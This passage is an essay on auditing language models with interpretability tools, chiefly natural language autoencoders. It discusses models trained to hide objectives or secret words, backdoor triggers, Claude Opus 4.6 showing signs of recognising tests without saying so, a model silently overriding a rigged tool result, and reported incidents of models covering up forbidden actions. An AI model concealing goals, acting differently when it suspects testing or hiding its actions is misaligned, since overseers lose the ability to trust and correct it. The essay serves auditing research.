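The same tool can score well on varied text and badly on similar prompts. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15. The score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. For variants of a single prompt, the average squared distance from their own mean might be only 0.05, and the same error then gives a score of 1 − 0.15/0.05 = −2. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, found this pattern in the tools for three open models. When they varied the price of a can of soup in a maths problem, the average activation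 was a better guess than the reconstruction in all three. One tool's reconstructions did respond to the price, so a tool can track differences smaller than its error, but a good overall score doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What keeps the text readable

Nothing in the loss requires the text to make sense to people. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a *warm start*. They show Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, they penalise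 the verbaliser for drifting from the style it had after the warm start. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its next-token probabilities have moved.

The readable style comes from Claude, which was given the text but not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

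Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, tested how much the warm start matters by changing Claude's summaries and training new tools on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, every summary ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. The verbaliser dropped the sentence within 100 training steps, probably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. In another, they asked Claude to write false summaries. The tool trained on these scored 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained on honest summaries, although a judge model found 99.3 per cent of its claims implausible. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most of what reconstruction requires. A tool trained only on the part of each summary about the last word scored 0.67.

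Even with the tool trained on honest summaries, only 7.6 per cent of claims were plausible. Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better, at 64 per cent for claims about a text's theme and 24 per cent for claims about details, although its reconstruction score is lower (0.61). The experiment may therefore exaggerate the problem for large models, but it shows that a tool can get a good reconstruction score even when its text is almost entirely false.

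### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", the first plausible hint of Russian in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model used it and rarely referred to other foreign languages.

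The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found some. This is good corroboration, because the examples exist independently of the descriptions. But it doesn't confirm the descriptions' suggestion that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. A model trained on such examples might simply have learned to answer in Russian after certain English phrases, though the difference doesn't matter if the goal is only to repair the data.

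A tool that needs no question has an advantage here, since nobody would have thought to ask whether the model believed the user was Russian. Related tools called activation oracles answer questions about activations, but they can guess from the question itself. In tests described in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle was barely better than chance at predicting which of two answers a model was about to give.

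The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader look for references to being tested, flagging the transcript if there was at least one. In a test of destructive actions while coding, the model never voiced suspicion, but Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16 per cent of cases, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate exceeded 5 per cent in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

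Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. The rate was higher on most tests than in real use. It fell or stayed level when they made test prompts more realistic, though some of the differences were within the noise. It also rose when they steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they steered it away.

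An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the descriptions may have missed something. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions indicated such suspicion. A sample of 50 tokens can easily miss one passage in a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion contained no sign of it.

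### Identifying a state and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a sentence can identify a state without correctly describing what it does, and that reconstruction rewards only identification. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can roughly locate the activation from the part about the words. If that is enough, deleting the part about bad news doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a falsehood, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

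The reconstructor's design supports this argument, because what a state does depends on the layers after it, and the reconstructor doesn't have those layers. Suppose two models are identical up to the layer in question and both represent apologetic words there, but only one uses this representation to soften bad news. With the same reconstructor, any description would get the same score for both models, including the claim that the representation is used to soften bad news, which is true of only one. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the whole model and might describe the two cases differently, but training would not reward it for describing the difference correctly. An intervention like the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" could distinguish the two models.

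Šekrst and Geld apply the same distinction to the results about test awareness. These results show that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but that state could represent how artificial a prompt is, or its benchmark-style formatting, rather than a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld are right, but an auditor may not need to know which of these the state represents. The company with the code-writing model wants to know whether good behaviour will survive in ordinary work. If weakening the state makes the code careless, the company has its answer, whether the state represents tests or artificial prompts. The auditor would have to measure the quality of the code, because a change in the descriptions does not show that the behaviour has changed.

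### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervening. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description at the line break already refers to rabbits. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the activation at the line break:

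Δ = *R*(edited) − *R*(original)

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the edit's strength α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Šekrst and Geld accept that editing the words changed the reconstruction, which changed the rhyme. But they reply that the evidence came from the model's output, not from the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for a false description that pointed to the same region. They are right about the score. The experiment is also weaker evidence for the original description than it may seem, because adding "mouse" and subtracting "rabbit" could change the rhyme even if the activation at the line break encoded no plan. Replacing the whole activation with the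 edited reconstruction is a more direct test, and it had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement was made at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, and it consistently produced "mouse", so the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer on Opus 4.6.

In another experiment, the researchers edited the descriptions without naming the desired output. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the added vector may instead act like a new instruction in the prompt. The original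 behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

A random vector is also a weak baseline. Hu and Greenblatt found a description that seemed to show why the open model Gemma had got a maths problem wrong. When they corrected the mistake in the description and steered Gemma with the resulting difference vector, it gave the right answer. But a vector made in the same way from a different problem also worked 17 per cent of the time.

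### Deleting and falsifying single claims

A reconstructor that responds to truth should depend more on true claims than on false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. These trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

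Šekrst and Geld point out that the deleted claims were all about the input text, so none of them explained what a state does. They add that closeness to the right region would produce the same ranking, since a false claim about a related topic still points in roughly the right direction. The share of false claims also did not fall during training, although we would expect it to if training favoured truth.

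Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a more direct test on one released tool. The test treated the verbaliser's own description as true and checked whether the reconstructor produced a vector closer to the real activation from that description than from a rival one. The original description gave the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Against copies with a single false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it did so only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the margin of error included the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A false claim typically increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase increased it by 1.78.

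Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this, but the test used one small model and included only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Claims about a model's plans might fare better or worse. No reconstruction test has settled that, because checking those claims would require already knowing the plans.

### What the descriptions add to the transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They advise people to read descriptions for themes rather than details, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirm findings with other methods. They also warn that the verbaliser, as a full language model, may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the text.

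Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most, because an auditor can check a story about language switching against the training data but has no comparable record of a hidden motive. They recommend separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains it, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. This would be a sensible rule for audit reports, and would also stop readers from taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, since the penalty keeps the writing fluent whether or not it is accurate.

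Descriptions might help people even if training doesn't guarantee their truth. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thousands of experiments on unexpected behaviours. An AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of these agents predicted better than one that only read the transcript, although all three tools had helped in earlier audit contests.

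The tools' outputs nearly always described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one led to the other. Šekrst and Geld describe a similar gap, though it isn't limited to English descriptions, since the sparse autoencoder didn't help either. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may do better on more elaborate ones. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence", and apply this conclusion to Anthropic's published audits.

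A verbaliser may also be merely recovering the input and then guessing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that such methods could succeed on earlier benchmarks without access to the model's internals. Hu and Greenblatt asked Claude to invent ten descriptions from the statement of a maths problem alone. The best of these allowed as good a reconstruction as the real verbaliser's text, so the reconstruction score can't show whether a verbaliser has read the model's reasoning or guessed it well.

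Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) give better evidence that the descriptions can add something. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer a writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book. The model usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The activations therefore held information that the model couldn't report when asked, and the verbaliser put some of it into words. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did even better using only the original text.

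After early gains, further training made the descriptions worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind maths answers, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding accurate claims throughout training produced vague, hedged text. Rewarding them only briefly at the end worked better and made the claims more accurate.

### English in place of a dictionary

A natural language autoencoder makes weaker assumptions than a sparse autoencoder about how a model stores information. The verbaliser could in principle decode weekdays arranged on a circle or symbols stored in an onion code, because it is not limited to adding up directions. It also has no fixed list of concepts, so it can combine words to describe something that no single latent represents.

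A tool that describes activations in plain language assumes that English has words for the model's states and that a language model will pick words that fit what those states do. The second assumption is related to a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list as unproven, that a language model has better access to its own workings than an outside observer does. It also raises a difficulty that sparse autoencoders don't, because the verbaliser, the model that writes the descriptions, is a retrained copy of the model under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that a verbaliser will report honestly even if the original model would not, since training rewards it for encoding the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld answer that even a full encoding would only identify the state.

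These assumptions are much harder to state precisely. Researchers could write the idea that an activation is a sum of a few directions as an equation, and they used it to work out when a "starts with L" latent will miss "lion", but there is no equation for the idea that English has words for a model's states. A description can run to hundreds of tokens, so almost any state might count as describable in some roundabout way. The 20 to 40 per cent of variance that the reconstructions miss could reflect states that English has no words for, or ordinary states that the verbaliser described badly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention one case where the difference could matter, in which a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it.

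As with latents, an auditor can check a positive finding with ordinary prompts, without relying on these assumptions. But if no description of the coding model's activations mentions reviewers, the auditor needs a reason to think the tool's descriptions would have mentioned them if the model had represented them.

An auditor can get such a reason by putting a known concept into the model and checking whether the descriptions mention it. Bazzani and Mossing did this by adding steering vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. The standard tool was trained on layer 24, but its descriptions mentioned an added concept more reliably for activations from layers 12 and 18 than for those from layer 24. An auditor could run the same test with a vector for "nobody will review this". But a steering vector is a direction, so the test shows only that the tool can report a concept stored as a direction.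 The tool was supposed to remove the need to assume that concepts are stored this way.

Training a secret into a model avoids this problem, because training determines the format. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) worked with models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered models and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most but not all of the models.

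## Whether an audit can check its own assumptions

An auditor can accept that the theory behind the audit's tools is unsettled and still defend the audit. Researchers may not know whether networks in general store features as directions, but the auditor needs to judge only one network, can read every weight in it and can rerun any experiment. If the auditor can test each assumption on that network, it doesn't matter to the audit whether the assumption fails in others.

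Auditors can test their assumptions in several ways. Lan and colleagues suggest that they intervene instead of relying on correlations, run the same method on random models or scrambled labels, and try counterfactual inputs. Auditors can also compare methods that rest on different assumptions, and practise on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour.

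### Predictions written down in advance

Before changing latent 4,112, the auditor of the coding model could have written down two predictions. The first is that setting it to zero would lower code quality on test prompts but not on ordinary work. The second is that setting other latents of similar strength to zero would not lower code quality on either. If both predictions held, the auditor could rule out two other explanations: that any disturbance of that size worsens the model's code, and that removing this latent harms its coding in general.

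Writing the prediction down first matters because there are many ways to measure the quality of code. If an auditor looks at 20 independent measures, and each has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to change by chance alone, the probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an auditor who named a single measure beforehand.

A correct prediction can still rest on a wrong explanation. Interventions using the linear map that made gender seem to control verbs had the predicted effects, even on held-out sentences. The auditor's actual verdict is based on the result that nothing changed, which is weak evidence because the same thing would happen if latent 4,112 had nothing to do with tests.

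The auditor could strengthen that result by asking the altered model whether the prompt is a test. If the model normally answers yes and now answers no, the intervention has removed test-related information that the model uses for at least one purpose, so the unchanged code is stronger evidence. If the altered model still answers yes, it recognises tests in some other way, and the auditor should withdraw the verdict.

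### Hacking's two microscopes

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking asks why biologists trust what they see through microscopes. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets, which might have been artefacts of the technique. Biologists fixed the platelets on a fine grid with lettered squares, looked at the same squares through a fluorescence microscope, which works by quite different physics, and found the dots in the same places. Hacking argues that it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same artefacts, so biologists can believe the dots are real without first having a theory of what they are.

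This argument works only if the methods fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss a tenth of the features that matter, and their failures are unrelated, together they will miss only 1 per cent of those features. But if each misses exactly the features that aren't directions, both will miss the same 10 per cent, and the second method will find none of the features the first missed.

Linear probes, ordinary steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all assume that a network represents features as linear directions. When the coding model's fault depended on an exclusive-or of two conditions, a linear probe could not read the fault from a layer that stored only those conditions, and a sparse autoencoder would have no direction for it there either. If both methods found no sign of the fault in that layer, their agreement would not be evidence that linear methods are adequate.

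The same methods can still be independent in other respects. A probe doesn't use a dictionary, so if a probe and a latent pick out the same direction, the latent is less likely to be an accident of one seed. Whether two methods count as independent therefore depends on which error the auditor is worried about:

| Evidence | Assumption about how the model stores things | Other sources of error |
|---|---|---|
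| Linear probe | The property lies along a direction | Unrepresentative labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features are directions and few are active | Loss, dictionary size, seed |
| Single neurons | Most neurons have one main job | Automatic descriptions, J-lens readings |
| Natural language autoencoder | No particular format, but English has words for it | Guesswork by the verbaliser |
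| Training data and behaviour | None | Documents or prompts that nobody looked at |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case in which two of these methods agreed. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph showed that a latent for "ends in 91", active since the model read the question, outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output.

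The agreement is some evidence, because an attribution graph isn't prone to guessing the way a verbaliser is. But it covers only part of the descriptions, which also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer. Because these references didn't appear any earlier, the researchers took them to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The part of the graph about 91 and 92 can't show which reading is correct.

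The mistranslated training examples behind the model's language switching were better corroboration, because a training document can't share an error with a tool that reads activations. Lan and colleagues propose recording the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims that each finding depends on. An auditor could then see when two methods that agree rely on the same assumption.

### Random directions and innocent models

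A control is a case where the thing an auditor is looking for is known to be absent. If the method gives the same result there, the result is not evidence that the thing is present. For example, automatic labels for latents scored about as well on large random networks as on trained ones.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. An earlier Anthropic post had reported that probes built from a few simple questions could detect when such models were about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions in that post and steered the models along it, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. Without that comparison, they might have credited the probe with an effect that any steering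 of the same strength would have. The result doesn't refute the claim that probes can detect the behaviour, because the steering was meant to remove it. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an auditor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

Audits also need innocent models as controls. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit other models by talking to them. When they rewarded it for conversations that looked concerning, or for identifying a behaviour planted in the target's instructions, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and devoted half the training to avoiding false alarms on innocent targets. The auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6 out of 100, and its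 investigations scored slightly higher than those of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. These auditors don't look inside their targets, but a person with a dictionary of 100,000 latents could just as easily find something suspicious in an innocent model.

Controls protect only against errors that somebody has thought of. The usual control, removing random neurons, did not expose the mistake about Yavuz's capital-city neurons. To choose a useful control, an auditor needs some idea of how the method might fail, which is itself a small piece of theory.

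### Contests to find a planted objective

None of these checks tells an auditor how often a search that finds nothing has missed something. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a certain hidden behaviour, and *d* the share of such behaviours that the search detects. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

P(behaviour present | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

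If *p* is 20 per cent, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2 per cent when the search detects nine hidden behaviours in ten, but only to 17 per cent when it detects two in ten. To estimate the detection rate *d*, auditors need models with known hidden behaviours.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of getting high scores from *reward models*, which score another model's answers during training and can have systematic biases. They trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The documents described 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

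Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model from outside and did not find the objective.

The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so the contest doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Automated versions of the contest have helped separate the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which AI agents did the auditing. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

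For their own contest in 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text. The auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find out that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could discover this without any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that connected this with "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, whether or not agents had the data. It had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

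The agents sometimes did worse when they had access to more data. Those that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there when they could. When they had only the early text, searching alone worked well, and adding the natural language autoencoder did not help further.

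This is good evidence that a verbaliser can describe information in a model even if that information was absent from the verbaliser's training text. However, the researchers initialised the verbaliser from the altered model, so its weights already contained the invented study. They also placed it just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a latent for reward-model bias. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through, where they had put their main verbalisers for other models, often included particular biases but never the idea behind them. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily have chosen the later layer and missed the objective.

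In similar tests, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron of an altered model with the same neuron in the original, a method that doesn't need a learned dictionary. The altered models had backdoors, *emergent misalignment* (broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples), or a preference picked up from apparently unrelated data such as lists of numbers.

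The method needs the original model. A company auditing its own model will usually have earlier versions to compare it with, but if those are months older, much else will have changed too. The largest differences also aren't always the important ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the latents whose activity differs most between two models need not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour.

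### Traces of narrow training

High success rates on model organisms may partly reflect how researchers make them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models. Some had learned false facts, some gave risky financial or medical advice, one loved cats, and some were concealing a secret word. The researchers ran each altered model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer, at each of the first five tokens:

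δ = average of (*h*(altered) − *h*(original))

The difference usually revealed what the new training had been about, even though the text had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. When the difference was added to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with text about baking cakes.

They then gave these results to an AI agent, which could ask the two models five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the training in 91 per cent of the organisms and gave a fuller description, with specific details right, in 30 per cent. The best agent without the activation differences achieved 39 per cent and 1 per cent with 50 questions.

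The researchers present these numbers as a warning, though a mechanistic auditor might welcome them. They suspect a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes in its activations whatever the prompt. They tested this by resetting the altered model's activation along δ to the original model's value. All three models they tried got worse on the new training data, and two got better on ordinary text.

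Mixing ordinary text into the training weakened the traces. When there was as much ordinary text as training documents, no agent identified more than the broad topic on average. In some models, the added text also weakened learning of the false facts. A modest change in how researchers plant a behaviour can make a nearly reliable method mostly fail. Minder and colleagues also found that ordinary chat training, which is much broader, leaves few or no traces.

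Model organisms can be too hard to audit as well as too easy. Rosu and Wang mention AuditBench, a 2026 set of altered models, on which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed when researchers had hardened the models against them. A search can detect close to 100 per cent of behaviours or close to none, depending on how the organisms were made, and nobody knows which method best imitates a behaviour that arises by accident.

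### Collins and the substitute signal

The sociologist Harry Collins described a circle of this kind in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which should ring very faintly as a wave passes. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. They could tell whose detector was good only if they knew whether detectable waves were reaching the earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins calls this the *experimenters' regress*. He argues that no experiment could end the dispute by itself, and that the scientists settled it through negotiation.

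Weber's critics tried to break the circle by calibrating the bars with electrical pulses that imitated waves. Their method of analysis picked out the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might look different from pulses. Collins points out that such calibration works only if the substitute signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real one.

A model organism is a substitute signal in this sense. If a company's auditor finds nothing and cites a 91 per cent success rate on model organisms, a critic can give Weber's answer, that a deception the model developed by itself might look different inside the model from one that researchers planted. The findings of Minder and colleagues support this objection, because they show one way the two probably differ.

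Hacking's lettered grid was also a substitute signal, and nobody objected to it. Its makers drew it at a visible size and shrank it photographically, so biologists knew what they should see through the microscope. The biologists also had good reason to think that light passes through a printed grid and a cell according to the same laws. Auditors don't know of any comparable laws that cover both planted and natural behaviours.

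The philosopher Allan Franklin has objected that Collins makes the physicists' decision look more arbitrary than it was. The critics had found an error in one of Weber's computer programs, and they still found no waves when they applied his method of analysis to their own data. Franklin's objection is fair, and it suggests that a dispute about an instrument can be settled for good reasons without a complete theory. But the physicists could use a theory of gravitational waves to predict roughly what a wave should do to a bar. An auditor has much less basis for predicting what a natural deception should do to a network.

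### Which models share mechanisms

An auditor who generalizes from a model organism to a production model needs a reason to think that the two share the relevant mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares this to inferring facts about a population from a sample, and complains that researchers can seldom say which population they mean. Model organisms are a particularly awkward sample because researchers build them for study instead of drawing them from the models that companies release.

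Trott lists five ways a mechanism might be the same in two models: its parts may do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit in the same place, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. To test some of these, Trott looked for attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The models were Pythia networks of four sizes, with each size trained from nine random seeds.

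Such heads appeared in all four sizes at about the same time, after roughly a thousand training steps, though the larger models developed them earlier and relied on them more strongly. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation over training. The heads' positions varied much more. An auditor could therefore expect a new model of this family to have such a head, but couldn't assume it would be in the same position as in the last one.

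This is one of the most favourable cases. Looking at the previous token is simple and obviously useful for predicting the next one, so there is reason to expect every language model to learn to do it. Nobody has a similar argument about how a model must represent deception, or the fact that it is being tested.

Some results on misbehaviour do transfer between models. Soligo (2025) computed a "misalignment vector" by comparing a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that vector restored good behaviour in other models with emergent misalignment, even though their training data ranged from insecure code to bad medical advice and extreme sports. The vectors from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.014 (1/√5,120) of zero, so the match is hardly due to chance, even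 if real activations aren't spread evenly.

The altered models could all be using something that existed before the extra training. Shone and Dunlap likewise conclude from their comparisons that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If so, planted behaviours are largely made of natural parts, which is the best reason to expect that methods tested on them will work elsewhere. But an auditor can't count on this for every behaviour. Harabor and colleagues found no single push that switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without damaging some of them.

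A more systematic approach is to compare a new model with several familiar ones. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one sparse dictionary jointly on four open models from different companies, so that each latent has a direction in every model. They call this an atlas. To add a new model, they run it and the four others on the same text and fit one matrix *D* that predicts the new model's activation *h* from the latents *z* active in the others. Whatever the atlas can't predict is the residual:

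*r* = *h* − *D z*

They train a second sparse autoencoder on the residual alone, and the auditor looks there for anything peculiar to the new model.

To test the method, Wu and Che planted three hidden objectives in each of two models that were not used to build the atlas. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual latents in six runs, and the planted objective came first in all six. An ordinary sparse autoencoder and a dictionary trained on one pair of models both failed this test. Intervening on the residual suppressed all three objectives in both models and left matched controls unaffected.

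The atlas makes real progress by replacing a vague assumption that models are alike with measurements of how alike they are. But it left 59 per cent of the variance in one new model's activations and 73 per cent in the other's unexplained, compared with 31 to 53 per cent in the models it was trained on. Much of this residual may be unremarkable.

For the second of these models, Qwen 2.5, the residual contained a cluster of latents about emergency powers, suspending the media and putting public order before individual rights. Steering along the cluster changed how often the model refused political questions and how it framed them. Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to their panel of four models, not as a fact about Qwen alone, and the cluster might not have appeared in the residual with a different panel.

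The comparison also depends on the other models in the panel not sharing the fault an auditor is looking for. A planted dessert brand is easy to isolate because no other model has it. If common training methods taught every model in the panel to deceive testers, that behaviour would look normal in the atlas. An auditor might still notice it from its label, but the comparison wouldn't single it out. And since the atlas uses sparse latents and linear maps throughout, it can't reveal a difference that only a non-linear method could detect.

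### Chang and the history of the thermometer

Physicists once faced a circular problem like Collins's and solved it. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes the case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to measure temperature, which required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

People first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. They accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with that sense, and then used the thermometers to correct it. For example, the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives one reading. Chang calls this kind of process *epistemic iteration*. Each standard is good enough to build the next, which then shows where the earlier one was wrong.

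In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault improved thermometers while assuming almost nothing about heat. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, since a body can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had fixed the scale, but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Thermometers filled with air at different densities continued to agree, so Regnault preferred air.

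Auditors can apply Regnault's test by checking whether instruments of the same type give the same results on the model being audited. Some instruments fail. Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds often learn different latents, and some circuit searches find different circuits when run with different settings. An auditor doesn't need a theory of representation to see that such results are unreliable. Passing the test is less informative, because instruments can agree and all be wrong.

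Interpretability researchers have also corrected their instruments in the way Chang describes. With better labels, they found OthelloGPT's linear representation of the board, and with a later lens, they found "Italy" at the word "Verona", where the J-lens had not detected it. In both cases they had an independent standard, as early users of thermometers did, because they knew the rules of Othello and where Verona is.

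Chang's account therefore fits audits that look for things people can recognise in a text or a task, such as its language, subject or an intermediate step in a sum. Auditors looking for a hidden motive have no starting point comparable to the sense of warmth, so Collins's account describes their situation better. Hacking's argument applies to individual positive findings, especially when the second source of evidence lies outside the network.

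Auditors could begin to escape the regress by collecting natural cases in which somebody has confirmed the answer. The language switching in Opus 4.6 is one, since the faulty training examples turned up afterwards. More may soon come from Anthropic's interpretability team, which now gives present-day safety work priority over its old aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This work includes investigating incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Whenever other evidence confirms the cause of an incident, auditors gain a test case that nobody planted. But somebody had already noticed all these behaviours, so a high success rate on them would be weak evidence of how often the same instruments miss unnoticed ones.

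## Whether the dependence calls for a general theory

Auditors can test some of their assumptions on the model in front of them. For the rest they rely on what researchers have found in other models, and it is tempting to conclude that auditing has to wait for a general theory of neural networks. But someone who says that audits depend on theory could mean any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

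- An audit needs some assumptions about how the model works.
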